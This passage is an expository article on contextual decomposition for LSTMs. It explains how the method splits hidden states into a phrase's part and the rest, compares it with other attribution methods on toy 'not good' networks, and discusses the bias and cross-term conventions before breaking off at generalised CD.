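# Contextual decomposition: splitting a recurrent network's prediction between words, and the cost of tracing their interactions

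## What an LSTM computes and what a word's contribution could mean

Contextual decomposition (CD) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Given a trained network and a sentence, CD measures how much any word or run of words in the sentence contributes to the network's output. Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced the method in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) for sentiment analysis, which classifies a text such as a film review as positive or negative. LSTMs were then a standard component of language software, and most methods for explaining them scored words one at a time.

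A word's effect in a sentence depends on the words around it. "Good" makes a review more positive, but "not good" makes it more negative, and it is not obvious how much of that negative effect to attribute to "not", how much to "good" and how much to the combination. Dividing it up requires a rule for sharing out joint effects, and a long sentence has a great many of these effects.

### The equations

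An LSTM receives a sentence as a list of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, one per word. It maintains two further vectors: the cell state $c_t$, which is its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which is its output at step $t$. Both start at zero. At each step the network computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
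g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + g_t \odot i_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ hold weights and the vectors $b$ hold constants (biases), all fixed once training ends. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

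The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates with entries between 0 and 1, so multiplying another vector by a gate sets how much of that vector passes through. The candidate $g_t$ holds new content for the memory. Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, draws the intuition from the fifth line, where the forget gate $f_t$ shrinks parts of the old memory and the network then adds the candidate, scaled by the input gate $i_t$. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state.

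After the last word, a linear layer multiplies $h_T$ by one row of output weights per class. The result, $W_j h_T$ for class $j$, is that class's logit, an unnormalised score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(W_j h_T)}{\sum_k \exp(W_k h_T)}$$

A network small enough to follow by hand illustrates this. It has one hidden unit, so every state is a single number. Each word is also a single number: −1 for "not", +1 for "good" and 0 for a blank. The LSTM's only nonzero weights are $W_g = 2$ and $V_i = 10$, and all biases are zero, so the forget and output gates stay at $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The output weight is 10 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. The weights are hand-picked rather than trained, so that negation happens in one visible place.

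| | after "not" | after "good" |
|---|---|---|
| input gate $i_t$ | 0.500 | 0.096 |
| candidate $g_t$ | −0.964 | 0.964 |
| cell state $c_t$ | −0.482 | −0.148 |
| hidden state $h_t$ | −0.224 | −0.074 |

The word "not" makes the hidden state negative. At the next step, that state lowers the input gate from 0.5 to 0.096 through the weight $V_i$, so little of the positive candidate from "good" enters the memory. The positive logit is −0.736, which softmax converts to a probability of 0.32. With a blank in place of "not", the logit is 2.239 and the probability is 0.90.

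### Where words interact

Words interact most obviously where an LSTM multiplies a gate by another value. In $i_t \odot g_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the candidate $g_t$ both depend on the current word through $x_t$ and on all earlier words through $h_{t-1}$. Suppose the gate were a sum $a + b$, with $a$ from the current word and $b$ from earlier ones, and the candidate were likewise a sum $p + q$. Their product is $ap + aq + bp + bq$, where $ap$ depends only on the current word, $bq$ depends only on earlier words, and $aq$ and $bp$ depend on both. The product $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ also mixes the two sources, because the current word helps determine how much information from earlier words is kept. Murdoch and colleagues built contextual decomposition (CD) on this observation about gates.

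That supposition has a problem, because a gate is an activation function applied to a sum of contributions rather than a sum itself. For example, $\tanh(1) + \tanh(1)$ is 1.52, while $\tanh(1 + 1)$ is 0.96. The difference of 0.56 belongs to neither input alone. Activation functions therefore mix words as well, and a method that computes separate contributions has to choose how to divide the difference. Both kinds of mixing occur in the toy network, where "not" acts inside a sigmoid that then multiplies the candidate from "good".

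### Word scores, phrase scores and interactions

A word score is a number assigned to one word in one sentence for one class. It is positive if the word raises that class's logit and negative if the word lowers it. A phrase score is the same kind of number for a run of words taken as a unit. The interaction score of two words or phrases is the score of the combined phrase minus the scores of its parts.

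For the toy network, the simplest scores come from keeping some words, blanking out the rest and recording the positive logit. Two blanks give 0, "not" alone gives −1.182, "good" alone gives 2.239, and the full phrase gives −0.736. The interaction is therefore

$$-0.736 - (-1.182) - 2.239 = -1.793.$$

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give the general form. If $F(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present, and $T$ is some set of other words, the interaction of words $i$ and $j$ is

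$$F(T \cup \{i,j\}) + F(T) - F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T \cup \{j\}).$$

This is zero when adding $j$ has the same effect with or without $i$. It can also account for most of the change in output, as in a convolutional sentiment network where their index assigned the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" an interaction worth 0.778 of the total.

One additive score per word has no room for this quantity. Imagine a second network in which "not" always lowers the logit by 2.08 and "good" always raises it by 1.34, whatever else is in the sentence. It outputs −0.74 for "not good", just as the toy network does. A reader who sees only the scores −2.08 and +1.34 cannot tell whether "not" disabled "good" or merely outweighed it. (These happen to be the toy network's own Shapley values, worked out below.)

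Scores from trained networks have the same ambiguity. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) averaged word scores over 213 two-word phrases like "not good", using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. Towards the class "negative", the negation averaged 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. These scores are equally consistent with "not" reversing the positive word and with "not" being a very negative word itself. An earlier study with the same technique, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017), suggests that reversal is closer to the truth. It found that "not" counted towards "very negative" before words like "funny" and against it before words like "horrible". Seeing this requires comparing sentences, because within a single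 sentence interactions are "lumped together" with what a word does alone, as *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) puts it.

Individual words sometimes contribute almost nothing on their own. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) describes a positive review in which single words had almost negligible importance to BERT, a transformer language model, while "couldn't" and "stop" had a strong positive interaction. Interactions also don't have to follow grammar. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) reports a negative interaction for "a good".

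### The Shapley value

Game theory has a standard rule for dividing a joint result. In the version that Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, sets out, players join a group in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises what the group can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big(v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big),$$

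where $v$ is the earnings of a group and $P_i$ is the set of players who arrived before $i$. Take two players, one with a left glove and one with a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar and a single glove for nothing. Whoever arrives second adds the whole dollar, each player arrives second in half of the orders, and so each has a value of 50 cents.

In the toy network the players are words. "Not" adds −1.182 if it joins first and −0.736 − 2.239 = −2.975 if it joins after "good", for an average of −2.08. "Good" adds 2.239 if it joins first and 0.446 if it joins after "not", for an average of 1.34. These averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to the full logit. With two players, each Shapley value equals the word's score alone plus half of the interaction.

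The argument for choosing the middle is that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying four conditions, as Dhamdhere and colleagues recall: the shares add up to the total change, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. These conditions are reasonable, but they do not settle every case. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The Shapley value gives each input one half, while their method gives everything to $x_1$, the input that limits the result. They call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". CD uses the Shapley average just for the few terms inside each activation function.

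### How the methods of 2018 scored a word

Murdoch and colleagues compared CD with four existing methods.

Gradient times input takes the derivative of the output with respect to each entry of a word's vector, multiplies it by that entry and adds up the products. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network for all words together. But a derivative describes a function only very close to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the score of $x$, the only input, is also zero. LSTMs contain many functions that flatten out like this. In the toy network, tanh is nearly flat at ±2, so the scores of both words are far too small.

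Integrated gradients is their remedy. It collects derivatives along the straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$(x_k - x'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, and the method requires choosing a baseline. Murdoch and colleagues say they chose a sequence of full stops after extended experimentation and correspondence with the method's inventors.

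Occlusion, or "leave one out", blanks a word and records how the output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to text by setting a word's vector to zero and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative. For example, a bidirectional LSTM gave the correct label a higher likelihood when "revelatory" was erased from a negative review that began "flat, but with a revelatory performance". Occlusion needs a separate forward pass for every word. It also gives the network sentences with blanked words, and a network may behave erratically on input unlike its training data.

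Cell decomposition works from the LSTM's own equations, and CD grew out of it. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, first scored a word by the change in $\tanh(c_t)$ at its step. This produced many false positives, because later forget gates can erase what a word has written. They therefore unrolled the memory into one term per word, each shrunk by all the forget gates that come after it:

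$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

Adding these terms in sentence order and passing each running total through tanh, the output gate and the output weights gives a series of logits. A word's score is the step in the series at which its term comes in. (Murdoch and Szlam exponentiate the scores, so that they multiply instead of adding.)

For "not good", the toy network yields these scores towards the positive class, with zero as the blank and the baseline:

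| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.29 | 0.07 | −0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.97 | 1.24 | −0.74 |
| Occlusion | −2.97 | 0.45 | −2.53 |
| Cell decomposition | −1.18 | 0.45 | −0.74 |
| Shapley value | −2.08 | 1.34 | −0.74 |

(Sums may differ in the last digit because of rounding.) All five methods give the same signs, but the score of "good" varies from 0.07 to 1.34 even though the network is fully known. Apart from gradient times input, which misses the size of the effect, the methods differ mostly in how they assign the interaction of −1.79 between the two words. Occlusion includes all of it in both words' scores, so their sum overshoots the logit. The Shapley value splits it equally. Cell decomposition assigns all of it to "good" because the small input gate appears in the term for "good", even though "not" closed the gate.

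These methods are not much help with phrases. Murdoch and colleagues scored a phrase with gradients, integrated gradients or cell decomposition by adding up the scores of its words, which makes the interaction zero by construction. Occlusion can blank several words at once, and it was the only one of the four methods from which they could extract interactions.

CD aims to score any phrase the user picks, using only a trained model and one input, without retraining or changing the network. It runs through the LSTM equations with every state split into two parts, one due to the phrase and the other involving anything else. The score is on the logit scale, so one can read it much like a coefficient in a logistic regression.

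## Splitting each state into a phrase's part and the rest

To use CD, a user first picks the phrase in focus, which can be any unbroken run of words $x_q, \dots, x_r$: a single word, a clause or the whole sentence. Murdoch and colleagues then write each of the LSTM's two states as a sum of two vectors at every step:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The inside part, $\beta$, holds the contributions of the phrase alone. The outside part, $\gamma$, holds everything else, including the joint effects of the phrase and other words. All four vectors start at zero, and the algorithm updates them word by word as it runs the LSTM. After the last word, the logits are $Wh_T = W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$, and $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's CD score, with one number per class. When there are two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, so Murdoch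 and colleagues subtract one score from the other to display a single number. In their sentiment models, the two scores were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so either score alone would have worked nearly as well.

The split is hard to carry from one step to the next because multiplying out the gates only works if each gate is a sum, and a gate is an activation function applied to a sum. The algorithm therefore first rewrites each activation function's output as a sum.

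### Dividing an activation among its inputs

With the previous hidden state already split, the input gate at step $t$ is

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i \beta_{t-1} + V_i \gamma_{t-1} + b_i).$$

It has four inputs: the current word, the inside part of the previous state, the outside part of that state, and the bias. Multiplying $h_{t-1}$ by the matrix $V_i$ splits cleanly into $V_i\beta_{t-1}$ and $V_i\gamma_{t-1}$, but the sigmoid doesn't split. CD needs one contribution per input, and the contributions have to add up to the value of the gate. For tanh and inputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the requirement is

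$$\tanh(y_1 + \dots + y_N) = L_{\tanh}(y_1) + \dots + L_{\tanh}(y_N).$$

Murdoch and colleagues call this linearising the activation. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, point out that the name is a little misleading because the functions $L$ are still nonlinear. The value of $L_{\tanh}(y_1)$ depends on all the other inputs as well as $y_1$, although the notation shows only $y_1$.

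The simplest way to meet the requirement is a telescoping sum, which Murdoch and Szlam had used in cell decomposition. It adds the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change in output when it comes in:

$$L'_{\tanh}(y_k) = \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} y_j\Big)$$

The intermediate values each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the contributions add up to the final output.

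But the answer depends on the order in which the inputs are added. Take two inputs, 1 and −0.5, for which the output is $\tanh(0.5) = 0.462$. If 1 comes first, it gets $\tanh(1) = 0.762$, and −0.5 gets the remaining −0.299. If −0.5 comes first, it gets −0.462, and 1 gets 0.924. The input of 1 gets more in the second order because tanh is steepest around zero. Adding it second moves the sum from −0.5 to 0.5, across the steep stretch on both sides of zero, while adding it first moves the sum from 0 to 1, which reaches the flatter part of the curve.

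In cell decomposition there was an obvious order, since the inputs were words and words come in sequence. Inside a gate there isn't one. $\beta_{t-1}$ and $\gamma_{t-1}$ are two halves of the same state, and nothing in the network puts one before the other or says whether the current word should precede them. Murdoch and colleagues therefore average over all the orders:

$$L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\tanh\big(S_{\pi,k} + y_k\big) - \tanh\big(S_{\pi,k}\big)\Big]$$

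Here $\pi$ runs over the $N!$ possible orders, and $S_{\pi,k}$ is the sum of the inputs that come before $y_k$ in order $\pi$. With two inputs there are two orders, and the formula becomes

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big).$$

For the inputs 1 and −0.5, this gives 1 a contribution of (0.762 + 0.924)/2 = 0.843 and −0.5 a contribution of −0.381. They sum to tanh(0.5) = 0.462.

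This is the Shapley value again, applied to a very small game whose players are the inputs to one activation function. The value of a group is the tanh of its sum. A positive input never gets a negative share, because tanh is increasing, but a share can fall outside tanh's range of −1 to 1. For inputs of 6 and −3, the shares are 1.495 and −0.500. A share of a gate can also be negative, which is how CD represents a word that closes the gate.

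For vectors, the algorithm does this separately for each entry. An activation in an LSTM has at most four inputs, so there are at most 24 orders to average over. The number of orders grows factorially, which would become a serious problem if many words each needed their own term.

### The bias and the leftover half

The same method leaves a remainder for a sigmoid. The telescoping sum starts from the function's value at zero, and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, whereas $\tanh(0)$ is 0. The contributions therefore add up to the gate's value minus 0.5. The remaining 0.5 must still be assigned, but the paper says only that the sigmoid's rule can be "analogously derived".

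The published code settles the matter. INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a software repository for later explanation methods, includes a lightly adapted copy of CD code under Murdoch's 2018 copyright notice. Its function for the gates takes three numbers: $a$, the input from the phrase; $b$, the input from outside it; and $c$, the bias. It returns these contributions:

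$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{bias:}\quad & \sigma(c)\\
\text{phrase:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(a+c) - \sigma(c)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(a+b+c) - \sigma(b+c)\big]\\
\text{outside:}\quad & \sigma(a+b+c) - \text{phrase} - \text{bias}
\end{aligned}
$$

The bias always comes first and is assigned all of $\sigma(c)$, including the leftover half, so it contributes 0.5 even when it is zero. The two-term formula then divides the rest between the phrase and the outside input.

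Murdoch and colleagues put the bias first because they "saw improvements" when they allowed only orders that start with it. There is also a case for this in principle. The bias is the same for every sentence and is present before any word arrives, so a gate's resting value seems to belong to it more than to any word. Splitting the half equally among the inputs would be worse, because even a blank word would get credit for holding the gate partly open.

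Jumelet and colleagues object to always putting the bias first. It then gets the same contribution however large the other inputs are, and they argue that this makes its share too large. They therefore average over all orders, including the bias. In $\tanh(1 + 1)$, for example, a bias of 1 gets 0.762 if it comes first but 0.482 on average. The effect can reverse when the inputs have opposite signs. In $\tanh(1 - 0.5)$, a bias of 1 gets 0.762 if it comes first and 0.843 on average. Jumelet and colleagues noticed how much the choice mattered only after their paper had been through review. Redoing the calculations changed their numbers but not their qualitative conclusions about how a language model handles grammatical number and gender.

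The code also differs from the paper's equations in how it handles the phrase's inputs to a gate. The equations treat the current word and the inside part of the previous state as separate inputs, even when both belong to the phrase. The code adds them together before dividing up the activation, as do Jumelet and colleagues, and this gives slightly different results. If a tanh receives 1 and 1 from the phrase and −1 from outside, the phrase gets 1.34 in total when its two inputs enter separately and 1.24 when they enter as a single input of 2. Merging also simplifies the arithmetic, because only two orders remain once the bias is fixed in front.

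### Multiplying out the gates

Once every gate is a sum, the products in the cell update are easy to expand. Each gate now has a phrase share, an outside share and a bias share, which superscripts can mark:

$$f_t = f_t^{\beta} + f_t^{\gamma} + f_t^{b}, \qquad i_t = i_t^{\beta} + i_t^{\gamma} + i_t^{b}, \qquad g_t = g_t^{\beta} + g_t^{\gamma} + g_t^{b}$$

The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, which consists of $\beta^c_{t-1}$ and $\gamma^c_{t-1}$, and this gives six cross-terms. The input gate multiplies the candidate and gives nine more. CD assigns each of these 15 terms to the inside or the outside part of the new cell state.

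The rule is that a cross-term counts as inside if both of its factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. Any term with an outside factor goes outside. For the input gate and the candidate, the assignments are:

| | phrase share of candidate | outside share of candidate | bias share of candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **phrase share of input gate** | inside | outside | inside |
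| **outside share of input gate** | outside | outside | outside |
| **bias share of input gate** | inside | outside | outside |

The forget gate's phrase share and bias share, each multiplied by the old inside part, stay inside. Its outside share multiplied by the old inside part goes outside, and so does the whole gate multiplied by the old outside part. In all, five of the 15 terms are inside and ten are outside.

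The product of a phrase share and a bias share has to count toward the phrase, because otherwise very little would. A gate with no other input is half open because of its bias share, and most of what a word writes to memory may get through because of this. The product of two bias shares is harder to assign, since neither comes from a word. Murdoch and colleagues always count it outside the phrase, while INK Lab's copy of the code counts it inside whenever the current word belongs to the phrase. Murdoch and colleagues' rule is one of several possible ways to sort the cross-terms, and the most consequential choice is where to count the product of a phrase share and an outside share.

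The last operation is $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. Tanh now has just two inputs, the inside and outside parts of the cell state, so the two-term formula applies directly:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t)$$

Contextual decomposition does not split the output gate $o_t$. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting it like the forget gate did not improve the results, and their code still contains the lines for it, commented out. Jumelet and colleagues do split it. An unsplit output gate scales both parts equally, whichever words set its value, so the inside part is not strictly due to the phrase alone. If the last word of a review lowers an entry of the output gate from 0.8 to 0.1, that entry of the inside part shrinks to an eighth of its size, even when the phrase in focus ended twenty words earlier.

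### The full recursion

Putting the pieces together, the new cell state splits into

$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta^c_t &= (f_t^{\beta} + f_t^{b}) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i_t^{\beta} \odot (g_t^{\beta} + g_t^{b}) + i_t^{b} \odot g_t^{\beta}\\
\gamma^c_t &= f_t^{\gamma} \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1} + i_t^{\gamma} \odot g_t + (i_t^{\beta} + i_t^{b}) \odot g_t^{\gamma} + i_t^{b} \odot g_t^{b}
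\end{aligned}
$$

These equations hold at every step. What changes is which share the current word belongs to. When step $t$ lies within the phrase, so that $q \le t \le r$, the word counts towards the phrase share:

$$i_t^{\beta} = L_\sigma(W_i x_t) + L_\sigma(V_i\beta_{t-1}), \qquad i_t^{\gamma} = L_\sigma(V_i\gamma_{t-1})$$

When $t < q$ or $t > r$, it counts towards the outside share:

$$i_t^{\beta} = L_\sigma(V_i\beta_{t-1}), \qquad i_t^{\gamma} = L_\sigma(W_i x_t) + L_\sigma(V_i\gamma_{t-1})$$

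The bias share is $L_\sigma(b_i)$ in both cases. The forget gate and the candidate follow the same pattern with their own weights, and the candidate uses $L_{\tanh}$.

The formulas in the paper's appendix need correcting before use. Murdoch and colleagues write the two cases as one formula, with conditions that switch the current word's terms on and off. In the outside part of the forget-gate product, the condition on the current word is printed as $t > q,\ t < r$ but should be $t < q$ or $t > r$. As printed, it adds the word's term in the middle of the phrase, where the inside part already contains it, and omits the term outside the phrase. In the outside part of the input-gate product, the condition $t < q,\ t > r$ is right only if the comma means "or", and there is a stray closing bracket.

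Murdoch's 2019 dissertation repeats the wrong condition and adds new errors. Its two-term formula ends in $\tanh(y_1)$ instead of $\tanh(y_2)$. This error makes the terms in $y_1$ alone cancel, so each input gets exactly half of the output regardless of the inputs' sizes.

Before the phrase begins, the inside parts are zero, because every inside term contains a factor from the phrase. During the phrase, its words add to the inside part of the cell state. The phrase can still have an effect after it ends, because what it added remains in the inside part of the cell state, and the inside part of the hidden state keeps feeding into the gates and the candidate at each later step.

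Later words can also make the LSTM forget the phrase. Suppose a phrase has left 0.6 in one entry of the memory, the forget gate has a bias of zero, and the next word lowers that gate to 0.1. The true memory shrinks to 0.06. CD splits the gate into a bias share of 0.5 and an outside share of −0.4, so 0.3 stays in the inside part and −0.24 goes to the outside part, which together make 0.06. CD therefore attributes the erasure to the word that caused it and leaves the phrase with a sizeable score. Cell decomposition would multiply the phrase's content by the actual gate and leave it with 0.06.

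This treatment is useful for finding out whether a review contained praise before a "but" cancelled it. It is less useful for measuring how much of that praise still affected the final prediction, because a phrase can keep a large score after the network has discarded nearly everything it stored.

The algorithm runs through the sentence once for each phrase in focus. At each step it multiplies the recurrent matrices by the two parts of the hidden state separately, so it does roughly twice the recurrent matrix work of an ordinary run, plus some extra evaluations of sigmoid and tanh. It doesn't need gradients or a baseline input. Jumelet and colleagues studied a language model whose LSTM starts from nonzero states, and they put those initial states in the outside part.

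### "Not good", worked through

The earlier toy network can't show the averaging because "good" had no effect on its input gate. In a slightly different one-unit LSTM, "good" opens the input gate and the hidden state left by "not" closes it. Here "not" adds 0 to the sum inside the input gate and −1 to the sum inside the candidate, and "good" adds 1 to each. The previous hidden state enters only the input gate, with a weight of 5. All biases are 0, the forget gate is fixed at 0.5, and the output gate is fixed at 1. The output weight for the positive class is 1, so the final hidden state is also the positive logit.

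| | after "not" | after "good" |
|---|---|---|
| input gate $i_t$ | 0.500 | 0.306 |
| candidate $g_t$ | −0.762 | 0.762 |
| cell state $c_t$ | −0.381 | 0.043 |
| hidden state $h_t$ | −0.363 | 0.043 |

(These figures and the ones below come from unrounded values, so the last digit may not always add up.) The network's prediction is almost exactly neutral, although "good" alone would have made it clearly positive.

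We first take "good" as the phrase in focus. At the first step, "not" is outside the phrase, so the inside parts are zero and the outside parts equal the full states, $\gamma^c_1 = -0.381$ and $\gamma_1 = -0.363$.

At the second step, the input gate receives 1 from "good", $5 \times (-0.363) = -1.817$ from outside and 0 from the bias. The bias takes its 0.5 first. The phrase share is then the average over the two remaining orders:

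$$i_2^{\beta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big([\sigma(1) - \sigma(0)] + [\sigma(-0.817) - \sigma(-1.817)]\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.231 + 0.167) = 0.199$$

The outside share is what remains, $0.306 - 0.5 - 0.199 = -0.392$. The gate starts half open, "good" opens it by another 0.199, and the memory of "not" closes it by 0.392.

The candidate needs no averaging. Its only input is the 1 from "good", so its phrase share is $\tanh(1) = 0.762$ and its other shares are zero. The inside part of the old memory is also zero, which leaves two terms for the new inside part:

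$$\beta^c_2 = (0.199 + 0.5) \times 0.762 = 0.532$$

The outside part collects the old memory of "not", halved by the forget gate, and the cross-term in which "not" closes the gate on the content of "good":

$$\gamma^c_2 = 0.5 \times (-0.381) + (-0.392) \times 0.762 = -0.190 - 0.299 = -0.489$$

The sum is 0.043, the actual cell state. The final tanh then gives

$$\beta_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(0.532) + \tanh(0.043) - \tanh(-0.489)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.487 + 0.043 + 0.454) = 0.492$$

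and $\gamma_2 = 0.043 - 0.492 = -0.449$. The CD score of "good" is +0.492.

With "not" in focus, the inside part after the first step is $0.5 \times (-0.762) = -0.381$. This is a bias share times a phrase share, because "not" adds nothing to the input gate. The inside part of the hidden state is −0.363, and the outside part is zero.

At the second step, the −1.817 that reaches the input gate belongs to the phrase, so the share of −0.392 does too. But the only thing it multiplies is the candidate from "good", which is now outside. The cross-term of −0.299 therefore goes to the outside part once more. The only inside term is the old memory multiplied by the forget gate's bias share, $0.5 \times (-0.381) = -0.190$. The outside part is $0.306 \times 0.762 = 0.233$, and the final tanh gives

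$$\beta_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(-0.190) + \tanh(0.043) - \tanh(0.233)\big) = -0.187.$$

So "not" scores −0.187, and $\gamma_2$ is 0.230. Occlusion, feeding each word in alone and the Shapley value divide the same output differently:

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | −0.187 | 0.492 | 0.305 |
| Occlusion | −0.463 | 0.231 | −0.232 |
| Feeding the word alone | −0.188 | 0.506 | 0.317 |
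| Shapley value | −0.325 | 0.368 | 0.043 |

Blanking out "good" lowers the output from 0.043 to −0.188, so occlusion gives the word a score of 0.231. This score is small because "not" has already closed most of the gate when "good" arrives. Feeding "good" in after a blank gives 0.506, because nothing closes the gate. CD's score of 0.492 is much closer to 0.506 than to 0.231.

The two are close because CD keeps the cross-term of −0.299 out of the score for "good", but they are not equal because the averaging makes the score depend partly on context. On its own, "good" opens the gate by 0.231. CD gives it a share of only 0.199, since the average includes an order in which "not" has already moved the sigmoid's input to a flatter part of the curve. The final tanh offsets this slightly. The two parts of its input have opposite signs, so the inside part of 0.532 receives a share of 0.492 instead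 of $\tanh(0.532) = 0.487$.

Such differences can build up in a deeper network. In a network that classifies photographs, Murdoch compared CD with blanking out a patch of an image and with feeding in the patch alone. The activations looked similar in the early layers but different in the later ones.

CD's score for "not" is also very nearly what the word would get by itself. It includes the mild negativity that "not" writes to memory but none of the negation. Neither word's score includes the −0.299, so the two scores add up to 0.305 instead of 0.043. If the user puts all of "not good" in focus, nothing is left outside and the score is 0.043. Subtracting the sum of the word scores from this gives −0.262, which is CD's score for the interaction between "not" and "good".

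CD's score for a word can differ from its Shapley value. In this example, CD gives "good" 0.492, while the Shapley value over the two words is 0.368 (the Shapley row). Murdoch and colleagues say their linearisation can be seen as an approximation to Shapley values, and averaging over all orders does give the exact Shapley value for the inputs to a single activation function. But CD then sorts the cross-terms by its own rule.

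### Two senses of "exact"

Murdoch and colleagues describe CD as computing "an exact decomposition", which is true in the sense that $\beta_t + \gamma_t$ equals the LSTM's hidden state at every step and in every entry. CD doesn't replace the network with a simpler model or drop any terms, and the only error is rounding. A comment in the code gives a test for this: the inside and outside scores should add up to the network's output minus the output layer's bias. The misprinted condition in the appendix would generally fail that test.

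In another sense, a decomposition would be exact if the network itself determined how much credit the phrase deserves. CD isn't exact in this sense, and the sum can't show it to be, because many other divisions have the same sum. Here is the score of "good" in the example under four conventions:

| Convention | "good" | Everything else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD as published | 0.492 | −0.449 | 0.043 |
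| Phrase always enters before outside inputs | 0.506 | −0.463 | 0.043 |
| Phrase always enters after outside inputs | 0.477 | −0.434 | 0.043 |
| Input gate's resting 0.5 counts as outside | 0.151 | −0.108 | 0.043 |

All four pass the test. The dissertation's misprinted formula would also pass if someone used it for the final tanh, although it would give "good" a score of 0.021 and leave everything else the same.

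The order of the inputs matters little in this example. The scores range from 0.477 to 0.506, and the published average falls near the middle. The second row equals the result of feeding in "good" alone because, when the phrase always enters right after the bias, the inside part goes through the same calculation as an LSTM that reads the phrase with blanks around it. This holds if the candidate has no bias and the output gate is the same in both runs. CD gives a different result from that experiment because it averages over orders.

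The gate's resting value of 0.5 matters far more. Counting it as outside cuts the score of "good" by more than two-thirds. The paper's equations don't show this value, so someone reimplementing CD from the text alone could assign it to the wrong part and still pass the sum test.

Each of these conventions has a reason, and the same conventions apply to every phrase and sentence, so comparisons between scores can be informative even if a single score has no uniquely correct value. The average over orders follows from treating the inputs alike. The position of the bias and the undivided output gate were chosen because they worked well in Murdoch and colleagues' sentiment experiments. The rule for cross-terms follows from their decision to credit a phrase only with what it does without other words. Jumelet and colleagues treat this rule as a setting that the analyst can change to suit the question,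 and changing it can move the −0.299 in "not good" between the phrase's part and the rest.

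## Deciding which interactions count as the phrase's own

CD credits neither word in "not good" with the cross-term of −0.299, in which "not" closes the gate on the content of "good". Jumelet and colleagues generalised CD so that an analyst can choose which cross-terms count as the phrase's own. They used this method, Generalised Contextual Decomposition (GCD), to study where a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, gets its information about grammatical number and gender.

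GCD starts from the same 6 + 9 = 15 cross-terms as CD, whose original rule counts five of them as the phrase's own. Any other selection would also pass the sum test, so the analyst has to choose the terms based on the question they are asking.

### When an outside word gates the phrase's content

In "The boys near the car greet", the verb is plural because of "boys". The words in between shouldn't affect the verb's form, but they do affect when the verb is due, and an LSTM can use its gates to hold back the information that the subject is plural until then. When CD scores how much "boys" contributed to the verb's form, it leaves out any effect those words have on the gates.

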